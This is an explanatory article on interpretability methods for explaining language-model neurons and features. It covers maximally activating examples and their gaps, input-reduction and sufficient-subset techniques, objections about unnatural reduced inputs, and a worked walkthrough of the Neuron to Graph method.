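# Minimal and diverse activating examples for explaining neurons

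## What maximally activating examples show and what they leave out

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes, at every point in it, how likely each possible next piece of text is. To do this, even a small model computes tens of thousands of intermediate numbers, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean. They usually start by finding the texts on which one number is largest and looking for something those texts have in common. If the top twenty texts all mention ice cream, the number probably has something to do with ice cream.

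Maximally activating examples are the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. They are easy to collect, and a reader can often guess from them within a minute what the neuron responds to. But the guess may be wrong, or right about only part of what the neuron responds to. Researchers try to make examples minimal by cutting each text down to the parts that affect the activation, and diverse by choosing texts that together cover everything the neuron responds to.

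### Neurons, features and activations

A model reads text as tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. For each token it keeps a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers updates in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. A neuron is one number in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block. If *r* is the vector that enters the block for some token, and *w* is the neuron's list of learned weights, then the neuron's activation on that token is

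*a* = σ(*w* · *r*)

where σ is a fixed function that passes large positive values through almost unchanged and squashes negative ones to around zero. The model computes *a* afresh for each token. The same word can produce a high activation in one text and none in another, because attention has brought different context into *r*.

Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated patterns. The standard explanation is that models represent more properties than they have neurons, so they spread each property over a combination of neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the most popular remedy, small add-on networks meant to separate these properties. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to reconstruct a model's activations using a few active units out of a very large number. A transcoder also uses only a few active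 units at a time, but it learns to approximate a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Here, "feature" means any unit that someone is trying to explain, whether a neuron or one of these learned units. The method of top examples works the same way for all of them.

### How researchers collect the examples

To find maximally activating examples, a researcher cuts a corpus into texts of a fixed length and runs the model on each one. For each feature, the program records the highest activation in each text and the position of the token where it occurs, called the pivot token. It then ranks the texts by their highest activation and keeps the top few. A single pass over the corpus is enough for all features. Neuroscope, a website that Neel Nanda built to accompany *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has a page for every neuron in a range of GPT-style models,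 each showing the neuron's top 20 texts.

In models of this kind, everything after the pivot token is irrelevant to the activation. GPT-style models read from left to right: attention at a given position can draw only on that position and earlier ones, and the feed-forward block draws on no other position at all. Since this holds in every layer, the activation at position *k* depends on tokens 1 to *k* and nothing else. A reader who notices that all the top texts continue in a similar way has learned something about what tends to follow the pattern, but nothing about what caused the activation. (The rule fails for models such as BERT, which read in both directions.)

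The later text can still show how a feature affects the model's predictions. Johnny Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a transcoder feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B for which the token right after the pivot was the digit 8 in every top example. An earlier labelling method had labelled the feature "citation numbers", but the better label was "say 8".

### Three gaps

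Top activating examples do not show which tokens caused the activation. Neuron 456 in one of Nanda's one-layer models, for instance, activates on "the" after "love" in what look like comments on arts-and-crafts blogs. The neuron may respond to the two words alone, or it may also require the gushing tone or some sign of a comment section. Every top text has all of these features, so reading the texts cannot show which ones matter. Shading each token by its activation doesn't help much and can mislead, because the shade on "love" shows the neuron's activation at "love", which may be zero even if "love" causes the high activation on the next word. Sharkey and colleagues trace many of the method's problems to the fact that top examples explain activations only by correlation. A causal explanation requires another method.

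Maximally activating examples may also repeat one pattern. The public database Neuronpedia has a transcoder feature whose top texts are overwhelmingly Python code, with many lines that load a tokenizer under the name of some model. Its label is "model name tokenizer loading". The label may be right, but near-copies of one line of code provide little more evidence than a single example, and they would look the same if the feature responded to the word "name" in any program.

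Finally, maximally activating examples cover only the top of the activation range. For one feature in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia lists a corpus of 16,384 texts of 128 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens, and reports that the feature is active on 0.742% of tokens. If that rate holds for this corpus, the feature is active about 15,600 times, and a list of twenty examples covers roughly one activation in 780. The list doesn't show what the feature does at moderate strength. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues note in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations of explanations also typically cover only the highest-activating inputs, which makes their results unreliable.

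Top examples are still useful, but they are better for showing that a feature is polysemantic than for ruling it out. If twenty texts share one theme, they show that the feature responds strongly to that theme, but not that it responds to nothing else. Four unrelated themes among the twenty would already be good evidence that the feature is polysemantic.

### What "minimal" means

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the word "bank" in the invented sentence "The river rose over the muddy bank and carried off the fence." An experimenter can remove the words after "bank" without testing them. To find out which of the earlier words matter, the experimenter removes tokens and measures the activation on "bank" again. The activation counts as kept if it is at least half the original, a threshold chosen in advance.

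| Tokens kept, up to the pivot | Activation on "bank" | At least half of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| all | 10 | yes |
| all but "river" | 7 | yes |
| all but "muddy" | 9 | yes |
| all but "river" and "muddy" | 2 | no |
| "river", "bank" | 8 | yes |
| "muddy", "bank" | 6 | yes |
| "bank" | 1 | no |

*T* is the full set of tokens, *a*(*S*) is the activation on the pivot when only the tokens in *S* remain, and θ is the chosen share.

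- A set *S* is sufficient if *a*(*S*) ≥ θ · *a*(*T*).
- A set *N* is necessary if taking it out of the text breaks the activation, that is, if *a*(*T* without *N*) < θ · *a*(*T*).
- A set is minimal if it is sufficient and no smaller set inside it is.

In the example, "river" and "bank" together are sufficient to activate the neuron, and so are "muddy" and "bank". Both pairs are minimal, so one text can have more than one minimal example. Neither "river" nor "muddy" is necessary by itself, but at least one of them must be present.

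This matters in practice because a text of *n* tokens has 2ⁿ subsets, and nobody tests them all. Every usable method takes a shortcut, and different shortcuts give different results even when the measurements are correct. For example, deleting one token at a time shows no context word that matters, while cutting words off the front until the activation drops leaves "muddy bank" and misses the connection to rivers.

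The size of the deleted pieces also matters. Nanda gives an admittedly contrived example of a neuron that activates on "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower". The model splits "Eiffel" into three tokens, "E", "iff" and "el". Deleting the whole word stops the activation, so the experimenter labels the neuron an "Eiffel Tower neuron". But the neuron might need only "E", "iff" and "Tower", in which case it would respond just as well with another token in place of "el".

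A more basic worry applies to all such tests: text with missing tokens is unlike the text the model was trained on, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that such perturbations can cause unusual behaviour. A drop in activation may mean that the missing token mattered, or only that the remaining text was strange.

### What "diverse" means

The word has three senses, and a set of examples can be diverse in one of them and monotonous in the others.

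Diversity of corpus means drawing texts from different sources, such as web pages, books and program code. Examples can only show patterns that occur in the corpus, and one well-known BERT neuron seemed to have a different meaning on each corpus. Diversity of activation level means taking examples from the middle and bottom of the range as well as the top. Diversity of pattern means that the examples differ in what activated the feature.

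A feature might reach an activation of 10 on legal Latin but only 6 on chess notation. The top twenty examples would then all be legal Latin, so grouping them by pattern would not reveal the chess. Sampling at lower activation levels would, provided the corpus contains any chess. If both patterns reach 10 but Latin is a thousand times as common, sampling at more levels may still return only Latin, and grouping a much larger pool of examples by pattern is more likely to reveal the chess.

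Minimal examples help show whether a feature's activating texts contain different patterns. Two long texts on different subjects may reduce to the same two tokens, in which case they share one pattern. But each minimal example comes from a single text, so it doesn't show how many other patterns the feature responds to.

### Nanda's statement of the task

Nanda's list of open problems proposed studying all this through a set of small experiments, which appear in the January 2023 post on techniques, tooling and automation. ML & AI Safety Updates' *AI improving AI* (2023), a newsletter from the first week of that month, reported the list as newly published and described its posts only up to the one on training dynamics, which comes directly before the techniques post.

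Problem 6.29 is the general problem of refining the technique of maximally activating examples to find minimal or diverse ones. The problems after it are suggestions for how to do this.

- 6.30: corrupt one token at a time, either by adding random noise to its embedding (the vector with which the model first represents it) or by swapping in a random token, and see which tokens matter.
- 6.31: do the same for randomly chosen directions in the space of neuron activations, and see whether real neurons look any more coherent.
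- 6.32: compare the examples with the output tokens that the neuron most directly makes more likely.
- 6.33: use another language model, such as RoBERTa or GPT-3, to find similar texts or to replace particular tokens, and check whether the neuron still activates.
- 6.34: look at examples from several quantiles of the activations, for instance the 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles.
- 6.35: build any of these into Neuroscope.
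- 6.36: truncate the text to find the minimal example, and count how often that works.
- 6.37: look for neurons that seem to have one meaning on Python code and one on web text, but turn out polysemantic when one studies both.

Truncation, corruption and substitution help identify which tokens mattered, and the later method Neuron to Graph combines versions of all three. Quantiles and a second corpus address coverage. The comparison with random directions in 6.31 differs from the others because it is a control, and it is arguably the most important. Sharkey and colleagues point out that top examples often yield plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions, so a tidy set of examples is weak evidence that the model uses the feature as a unit.

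Nanda also called the original technique "merely suggestive", in contrast to experiments that intervene on the model.

### What an explainer model sees now

Problem 6.39 in the same list was whether GPT-3 could spot the trend in a neuron's top examples. Using language models for this has since become routine. These explainer models read a feature's activating examples and write a short description, and Neuronpedia runs them on a large scale. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the site covers 8.6 million neurons in 10 models, in addition to its SAE and transcoder features.

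Neuronpedia's simplest current method, np_max-act, gives the explainer model excerpts from the top activating texts and a separate list of each text's pivot token. The excerpt setting is "24 tokens around max act". Two other methods use the same window and add the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes. One is modelled on Anthropic's labelling of features, and the other is newer and leaves more to the explainer's judgement. Lin's account of the Anthropic-style method also mentions a list of the tokens immediately after each pivot, which leads to labels like "say 8".

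The window truncates every feature's text to the same length, without measuring the activation on the shortened text. If it is centred on the pivot, about half of it comes after the pivot and cannot have affected the activation. The other half reaches back about a dozen tokens, which is more than enough for a feature that depends on the current word and the one before. But a pivot near the end of a 128-token text has over a hundred earlier tokens that might have contributed, and the explainer model doesn't receive most of them. Lin acknowledges that the method may do worse on subtle patterns that occur over longer texts, though at the time of writing Neuronpedia had not found a case where this was evident. Finding one would require testing whether the activation persists when the model being explained gets only the window.

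The window also doesn't reduce repetition. On the page for one Gemma-3-27B feature, the explainer model's reasoning appears where its answer should be, which reveals its input. The ten pivot tokens include "locked" four times and "time" twice, along with "Lookout", "alan", "something" and "DIAG". The explainer model, a small version of Gemini, tries several abstractions ("declaration", "specific word plus expected next element") but stops without giving a description. The lists don't show whether the feature has no single pattern or has one that depends on context the window cut off.

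A clean label can hide the variety of inputs that activate a feature. Lin reports a feature that the older method described as a mix of locations, political words and code. The new method labeled it "cities" because the output tokens were all cities. The new label is shorter and easier to read, and it may well be a good description of what the feature promotes, but the older description could be more accurate about what activates it.

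*Announcing Neuronpedia* says that maximum activating examples can be misleading, and gives this as a reason for letting visitors test features. Anyone can type in a text and see a feature's activations on it, as Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains. A visitor can delete words by hand, one by one, and see how the activation changes, but only for one feature at a time.

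## Early experiments in cutting an input down to what matters

Deleting words by hand and watching the activation is slow, but researchers had automated versions of this process years before Neuronpedia existed. Most of the early experiments cut down an image or a sentence and checked that the model's final answer, rather than a neuron's activation, stayed the same. Adapting such a method to neurons only requires replacing the probability of the answer with the activation on the pivot token. The results are harder to transfer, because a classifier has to give an answer for every input, whereas a neuron can stay inactive.

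### Removing parts of an image

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, investigated whether an image model trained to recognise scenes had also learned to recognise objects. The model was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters at every position in a picture. It was trained on 2.4 million photographs, each labelled with one of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, but not with the objects in it.

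They borrowed a method from vision research, where experimenters simplify a picture to find out what a person, or a single brain cell, needs from it. They divided a photograph that the network classified correctly into segments, then removed the segment whose removal lowered the score of the correct scene least. They repeated this on what remained until the network got the scene wrong. The final image contained approximately the minimum the network needed to classify the scene correctly.

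Automatically generated segments have no names, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure on photographs whose objects people had already outlined and labelled. The minimal images of bedrooms kept the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Minimal images of bookstores kept a bookcase in 96% of cases, and those of art galleries kept paintings in 81%. Nearly every bedroom has walls, and they often take up more of the picture than the bed does, so the frequency and size of beds probably don't fully explain why they were kept so often.

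A second experiment in the same paper studied single neurons. From a set of 200,000 images, the researchers took the ones that activated a neuron most. They moved a random patch, 11 pixels square, across each image three pixels at a time, which gave about 5,000 copies per image, each with a different spot covered. They recorded how much the activation changed for each copy and mapped the changes, with large changes marking the spots that mattered. They then centred each map on the place where the neuron was most active and averaged the maps over the images.

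The averaged map shows the area that the neuron depends on in practice, its empirical receptive field. The network's wiring sets an upper limit, the theoretical receptive field. In the shallowest layer measured, the empirical field was 17.8 pixels across, close to the theoretical limit of 19. In the deepest, it was 72 pixels across and the limit was 195, so the neurons there depended on only about 14% of the area that could have affected them. A neuron in a GPT-style model also has a theoretical receptive field, which is every token up to the pivot. Neuronpedia's 24-token window is effectively a single guess at the empirical field of every neuron.

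Sliding a patch, like deleting one word at a time, misses parts that can substitute for each other, such as two lamps in the same picture. The averaging also assumes that the neuron depends on a similar area in every image, which might not be true of a polysemantic neuron.

Zhou and colleagues used the receptive fields to crop each neuron's top 60 images to the relevant regions. They then paid crowd workers to name the common theme and mark the images that didn't fit, tasks that explainer models now do. For around 60% of the neurons in each layer, more than 75% of the images fitted the theme.

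### Input reduction

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) applied much the same procedure to sentences, and the remaining words mostly made no sense.

They defined the importance of a word as the drop in the model's confidence when that word is missing:

*g*(*xᵢ*) = *f*(*y* | *x*) − *f*(*y* | *x* without *xᵢ*)

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the answer the model originally gave, and *f*(*y* | *x*) is the probability it assigns to that answer. Calculating the importance of every word takes one run of the model per word. Feng and colleagues instead estimated them all at once from the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as each word's embedding changes), and the estimate picked the same words for removal as the full calculation. Input reduction removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others,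 and repeats for as long as the answer stays the same. To shorten the input further, they also used beam search, which follows several possible removals in parallel.

They tried this on three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question about a paragraph, and they shortened only the question. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and they shortened only the sentence being judged. In VQA, it answers a question about an image, and they shortened the question.

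The average length fell to 2.3 words on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. In one SQuAD example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to the word "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

People could not answer correctly from the reduced inputs. Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly, and gave the full inputs to one group of crowd workers and the reduced ones to another. The model gave the same answers for both versions because the reduction procedure never allows the answer to change.

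| Task | Human accuracy, full input (%) | Human accuracy, reduced input (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1, which credits partly correct answers) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |

Accuracy on the "neither" examples barely changed, presumably because people choose "neither" when they can't tell. The workers also compared each reduced input with a version of the original that had the same number of words removed at random. They preferred the reduced input between 42% and 62% of the time, which is close to chance.

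In one SQuAD example, the paragraph gives the practice locations of two American football teams, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Measured by the model's confidence, "Broncos" was the least important word. Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's answer stayed correct, with a confidence of around 0.9, even when the question was cut to "Where did practice Super?"

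Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence. Training rewards a model for high confidence on ordinary inputs but does not teach it to have low confidence on fragments. To test this explanation, they trained the models further to spread probability evenly over the possible answers when given a reduced input. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed about the same, and the average SQuAD remainder grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. In one example, the remainder changed from "did" to "spend Astor money on ?". Human F1 on the SQuAD remainders rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect.

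They also noticed that the importance of a word can change abruptly as other words are removed. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. This explains how a ranking of the words in the full sentence can look sensible even when the reduced sentence doesn't. It also means that a minimal example depends on the order in which words are removed, which is likely also true for a neuron whose activation depends on combinations of words.

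The models in these experiments were small by today's standards, and none was pretrained at large scale. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) repeated the reduction with BERT and XLNet, two pretrained transformers whose confidence should have been better calibrated. The remainders were just as short, with SQuAD questions shrinking from an average of 11.5 tokens to 2.3 with BERT and 2.7 with XLNet. In 85% of cases, BERT was more confident on the remainder than on the full question.

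Longpre and colleagues doubted that overconfidence fully explained the remainders, and found evidence that they weren't just accidents of one model. Models that differed only in their random starting point produced remainders with an average overlap of 57%, compared with 14% for randomly shortened questions. The remainders were also useful across datasets. When a model trained on one dataset received questions reduced by another dataset's model, this closed on average 46.6% of the gap between its scores on randomly shortened questions and on full ones. Penalising confidence on the remainders, as Feng and colleagues had done, lowered performance on unfamiliar datasets by 2.7 points on average, although the effect varied a lot. At least some of the remainders that look like nonsense may therefore contain useful information that people don't recognise.

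The most common result on SQuAD, in 40% of cases, was that reduction removed the entire question. The paragraph alone was enough for the model's answer, so reduction reveals nothing about the question. For a neuron that activates on its pivot token whatever comes before it, reduction would similarly remove all the preceding context, but that result would be informative because it shows that the context doesn't matter.

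Researchers still use this kind of reduction on newer models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts containing worked examples while preserving the propositional content of the output. Across six models and two sampling temperatures, it removed an average of 65% of the characters, ranging from 38% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87% for Llama-3.3-70B. It could mostly remove more for the larger models.

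### Sufficient input subsets

Both procedures above stop when the answer changes. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) argued that this is too early, and that the one part of the input that remains may not account for the decision. They proposed finding several "sufficient input subsets", each a small set of words or pixels that is enough for the model to reach the same decision when everything else is hidden.

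The method needs a threshold τ that the model's output must reach. It then works as follows.

1. Start with all the features visible. Try hiding each one, and hide for good the one whose absence leaves the output highest.
2. Repeat this until every feature is hidden, and record the order.
3. Bring the features back in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the output reaches τ. The visible features are one sufficient subset.
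4. Hide that subset permanently and start again with the remaining features. Stop when they can no longer reach τ together.

The neuron from the earlier example has an activation of 10 on "bank" in a sentence about a muddy river bank. Suppose τ is 5 and "bank" stays visible throughout, because the experimenter measures the activation there. Suppose also that the method first hides the words with little effect, leaving only "river" and "muddy" alongside "bank". Hiding "muddy" would then leave an activation of 8 and hiding "river" would leave 6, so the method hides "muddy" first and "river" last. It then restores words in reverse order, starting with "river". "River" and "bank" together reach 8, so they form the first subset. With "river" permanently hidden, the rest of the sentence still reaches 7, so the method searches again and finds "muddy" and "bank", which reach 6. With both "river"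 and "muddy" hidden, the activation is only 2, which is below τ, so the search ends.

An input has several minimal subsets whenever the model accepts alternative pieces of evidence. Carter and colleagues proved this for two simple cases. If the output is the maximum of several functions that each depend on different features, like a logical OR, the method returns a separate subset for each function. If the output is the minimum of those functions, like a logical AND, the method returns one subset that contains the features for all of them. Counting the subsets therefore reveals something about how the model combines evidence that finding only one subset would not.

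The subsets never overlap, because step 4 hides each one before the next search. This keeps the number of subsets small, but it can miss alternatives that share a word. Without the special rule for "bank" in the example, the first subset would have been "river" and "bank". Hiding both would have ended the search, and "muddy bank" would never have appeared. For the same reason, it is better to exclude the pivot from the subsets when applying the method to a neuron.

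The method hides every feature before building the subset back up because the output doesn't always fall steadily. Carter and colleagues show a handwritten 9 for which the classifier's confidence dipped below the 0.7 threshold and later recovered. Stopping at the dip would have left a much larger set of pixels than the one they eventually found, which gave a confidence of 0.704. Even so, the method guarantees only that removing any single feature from the subset would push the confidence below the threshold. Removing two at once might not, so the subset may not be minimal in the strict sense.

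The amount of computation is manageable. For a text of 128 tokens, one round of hiding takes at most 128 + 127 + … + 1 = 8,256 runs of the model, and many of these can happen in parallel.

Carter and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts how highly a beer reviewer rated the aroma. The typical subset contained 3.9% of the review, and most reviews had one or two subsets. They also built subsets by adding words in order of importance, using scores from three other methods. The typical length of these subsets was between 5.1% and 7.7% of the review, depending on the method, and with two of the methods the longest subsets contained more than 80%.

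They then grouped the subsets from many reviews by the words they shared. One group contained combinations of "grapefruit", "mango" and "pineapple", another was about crème brûlée, and a third consisted of general praise such as "smell amazing wonderful". Whole reviews would have been much harder to group, because they all also discuss colour, foam and taste. This is an early case of minimal examples helping to find diverse ones.

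### Removing tokens from a neuron's top examples

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, combined top examples with token removal to study neurons in a language model. They described the feed-forward block as a memory in which each neuron has a key, which is its list of weights, and a value, which is the vector it adds to the block's output in proportion to its activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same description and finds these neurons nearly as interpretable as SAE features.

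The model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each and was trained on text from Wikipedia. Geva and colleagues chose 10 neurons per layer at random, 160 in total. They split the training data into sentences and calculated each neuron's activation for every beginning of every sentence, such as "I", "I love" and "I love dogs" for the sentence "I love dogs". For each neuron they kept the 25 beginnings with the highest activations. The last token of each is the pivot, so these examples leave out the irrelevant later text found in ordinary top examples. They also leave out earlier sentences, so they can't show whether a neuron depends on the topic of a whole article.

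Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of a neuron's 25 texts, with one student assigned to each neuron. They labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the texts. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. For example, a neuron in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows.

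These figures show that people can find patterns in top examples, but the paper did not compare neurons with random directions, and only one annotator judged each neuron. Requiring a pattern to appear in at least three texts also excludes rarer patterns. The paper prints all 25 texts for one neuron in layer 5, and 21 of them end in "press", sometimes the verb and sometimes the news media. Two of those 21 are the same phrase, "she decides not to press". Three texts fit neither of the annotator's patterns, and two of those three end in "switched". A list of 25 is too short to tell whether this is chance or another pattern.

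To check the difference between layers, Geva and colleagues took 100 neurons per layer and the top 50 texts for each neuron. They removed the first token, the last token or a random one from each text and measured the relative change in activation. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This fits the annotators' finding that upper layers respond less to particular words.

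However, removing the last token is a harsher test than removing any other, because the activation for a text is the activation on its last token. Without that token, the experimenter is measuring the neuron on a different word. A large drop in the lower layers was therefore expected, and is weak evidence of which context words matter. The smaller drop in the upper layers is more informative, because it means those neurons are often already active one word earlier. Since the experiment removed only one token per text, it could not detect context words that substitute for each other.

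### The objection that reduced inputs are unnatural

With all of these methods, a drop may occur because the reduced input is unlike the training data, not because information is missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addresses this by removing the supposedly important features from the training data as well and training a new model on the result, so that the reduced inputs resemble what the model was trained on.

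Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found the argument incomplete. They pointed out that the cause of the drop is clear for any particular trained model, because the experimenter replaced some features and the output changed. They saw the problem as people expecting an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On unfamiliar inputs, the output depends partly on things nobody meant to ask about, such as the random initial weights. They imagined a model that learned to judge single words as positive or negative. An experimenter measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token and comparing the two outputs. The mask token never occurred in that training, so the model's output for it is arbitrary, and the word's measured importance depends on that arbitrary number.

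Their experiments suggest that the effect can be large. They trained models on ordinary texts plus copies with most of the tokens hidden, so that reduced inputs would resemble the training data. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, and accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points. They then searched at random for small sets of tokens that would preserve the model's confidence. On SNLI, an ordinary model lost no confidence on the best sets, while a model also trained on reduced texts lost about 15 points. The difference was small on the other datasets. Feng and colleagues may therefore have been able to shrink SNLI sentences to a word or two partly because the remainders were unlike the model's training data.

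Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, argued that the few pixels left after cutting down an image can be real evidence, however odd they look. They reduced small photographs to 5% of their pixels by backward selection. People classified these correctly only 19% of the time, but new networks trained only on the reduced images reached 92.5% on equally reduced test images, the same as networks trained on full images. With 5% of pixels chosen at random, accuracy was about 50%. So the selected pixels carried information that generalises to new images. Some of that information may come from which pixels were kept, though, since a trained network selected them to support its own prediction and their positions alone could hint at the class.

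The same study shows how much a remainder depends on the particular model. One network classified its own reduced images with 94.8% accuracy, but an otherwise identical network with a different random start classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Longpre and colleagues found that remainders of questions transferred well between models, perhaps because a dozen words contain far fewer subsets that are enough for a model to give the same answer than a thousand pixels do.

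A more modest response is to hide parts of the input less disruptively, since blacking out a region of an image can create a new pattern. In one example from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), a CNN classified a flatworm with random squares missing as a crossword puzzle. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces this example and notes that transformers are much less affected.

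The evidence on how to hide a word in text is mixed. In their beer review experiments, Carter and colleagues replaced hidden words with the average of all word embeddings, because deleting words or replacing them with zeros changed the output more. Hase and colleagues compared five methods by how well models kept their accuracy after losing random tokens. Blocking attention to the hidden tokens and replacing them with a mask token worked best, and zeros were up to 10 points worse. Filling the gaps with likely words from another language model was regularly more than 10 points worse, even though it produces the most natural text. But the measure may be unfair to this method, since the new words can change the correct label.

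Some of these replies don't work for neurons. Retraining produces a new model, and neuron 456 in the new model has no particular connection to neuron 456 in the old one. Retraining has problems even for its original purpose of comparing importance scores, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to blurriness. Further training on reduced texts would keep the neurons recognisable for a while, but it would change the neurons being studied.

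Feng and colleagues' explanation applies less directly to neurons. A classifier's probabilities must add up to one, so it has to favour some answer even when the input is just "did". A neuron's activation isn't constrained in this way, so if it stays high when a thirty-word text is cut to two words, that is better evidence that those two words matter. However, the earlier layers have also processed only the fragment, so the evidence still concerns the neuron's behaviour on an unusual text.

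An experimenter can hide the same tokens in several ways and trust only the results that agree, or put the remaining tokens into ordinary, unrelated text and check whether the neuron still activates. The first step of Neuron to Graph cuts words only from the front, which leaves an unbroken stretch of real text before the pivot but also keeps every irrelevant word between the first important word and the pivot.

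## Neuron to Graph: pruning, corrupting and substituting tokens

Neuron to Graph (N2G) turns a neuron's top examples into short token patterns, which a program can match against other texts to predict where the neuron will activate. It combines the truncation, corruption and substitution tests from Nanda's list. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a sample of neurons in a workshop paper, *N2G*. A longer paper, *Neuron to Graph* (2023), applied it to every neuron in a small language model.

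The patterns make definite predictions, so an experimenter can count how often they are wrong. A label such as "cities" makes predictions only after a person or a judge model has decided which tokens it covers.

### How the method works

N2G takes its texts from Neuroscope, where each top example is 1,024 tokens long. It processes every text separately until the last step.

It begins by finding the pivot token. If *a*(*k*, *x*) is the neuron's activation on the *k*-th token of text *x*, the pivot is at position

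*e* = argmaxₖ *a*(*k*, *x*)

The next step is pruning. The program discards everything after the pivot, which cannot affect the activation, and also everything before it. It measures the activation on the pivot alone, then puts back the preceding token and measures again. It continues leftwards until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full text:

*a*(*e*, *xₛ*…*xₑ*) / *a*(*e*, *x*) ≥ 0.5

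Here *xₛ*…*xₑ* is the continuous text from position *s* to the pivot. This pruned text, *y*, is usually much shorter than the original.

Some of the remaining tokens may still be irrelevant, so the program replaces each one in turn with a padding token, a filler symbol that normally serves only to make texts equal in length. The importance of token *k* is the share of the pivot's activation that disappears:

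*Iₖ* = 1 − *a*(*e*, *y* with token *k* corrupted) / *a*(*e*, *y*)

An importance of 1 means the activation fell to zero, 0 means it didn't change, and a negative value means it rose. In the workshop paper, a token counts as important if its value is above 0.75.

That formula also comes from the workshop paper. In the longer paper, the fraction is upside down, with the original activation on top. This is almost certainly a misprint, because it contradicts the paper's explanation that a token matters if corrupting it makes the activation much lower. If corruption reduced the activation from 10 to 1, the workshop formula would give 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, but the inverted one would give 1 − 10/1 = −9, so the most important tokens would get the lowest scores.

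Pruning and corruption narrow an example down, while substitution looks for other texts that also activate the neuron. The program hides one important context token and uses a second language model to find likely replacements. The workshop paper used BERT, and the longer paper used DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version. The program then runs each new text through the model under study. In the longer paper, the program keeps a text if the pivot's activation is at least half its value in the pruned text. The pruned text may already have lost half the original activation, so a variant can pass with only a quarter of the original.

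Hase and colleagues got poor results with likely replacement words, but this matters less here because the replacements are meant to find other words that activate the neuron, not to hide information.

Finally, N2G combines all the texts into a trie, a tree in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch. It stores the sequences backwards, starting with the pivot and moving left one token at a time. Each important token gets its own node, and each unimportant one becomes an "ignore" node, which matches any single token. An end node marks a complete path and stores the activation divided by the neuron's highest activation in the training data.

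To predict the neuron's activation on a token in a new text, the program looks for that token among the stored pivots. If the token is there, the program compares the preceding tokens with the branches below that pivot. The pattern matches if the program reaches an end node, and the prediction is the value stored there. If several paths match, the longer paper uses the highest value and the workshop paper uses the value from the longest path. If no path matches, the prediction is zero.

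For human readers, N2G draws the trie as a graph. It leaves out the ignore nodes and merges identical tokens at the same depth.

### A worked example

Suppose a neuron activates at 8 on "wine" in the invented text "She spilled a glass of wine", and below 1 on every other token. The pivot is "wine", and pruning must keep the neuron's activation on it at 4 or more.

| Step | Text given to the model | Activation on "wine" | Result |
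|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | "wine" | 1 | below 4, so add a token |
| Pruning | "of wine" | 1.5 | below 4, so add a token |
| Pruning | "glass of wine" | 6 | at least 4, so stop |
| Corruption | padding, "of", "wine" | 1.2 | 1 − 1.2/6 = 0.8, so "glass" is important |
| Corruption | "glass", padding, "wine" | 5.4 | 1 − 5.4/6 = 0.1, so ignore "of" |
| Substitution | "bottle of wine" | 5.5 | 92% of 6, so keep |
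| Substitution | "cup of wine" | 3.6 | 60% of 6, so keep |
| Substitution | "kind of wine" | 1.2 | 20% of 6, so discard |

The trie now has three paths, which run from "wine" through an ignore node to "glass", "bottle" or "cup". If the neuron's highest activation anywhere is 10, the stored values are 0.6 for "glass", 0.55 for "bottle" and 0.36 for "cup".

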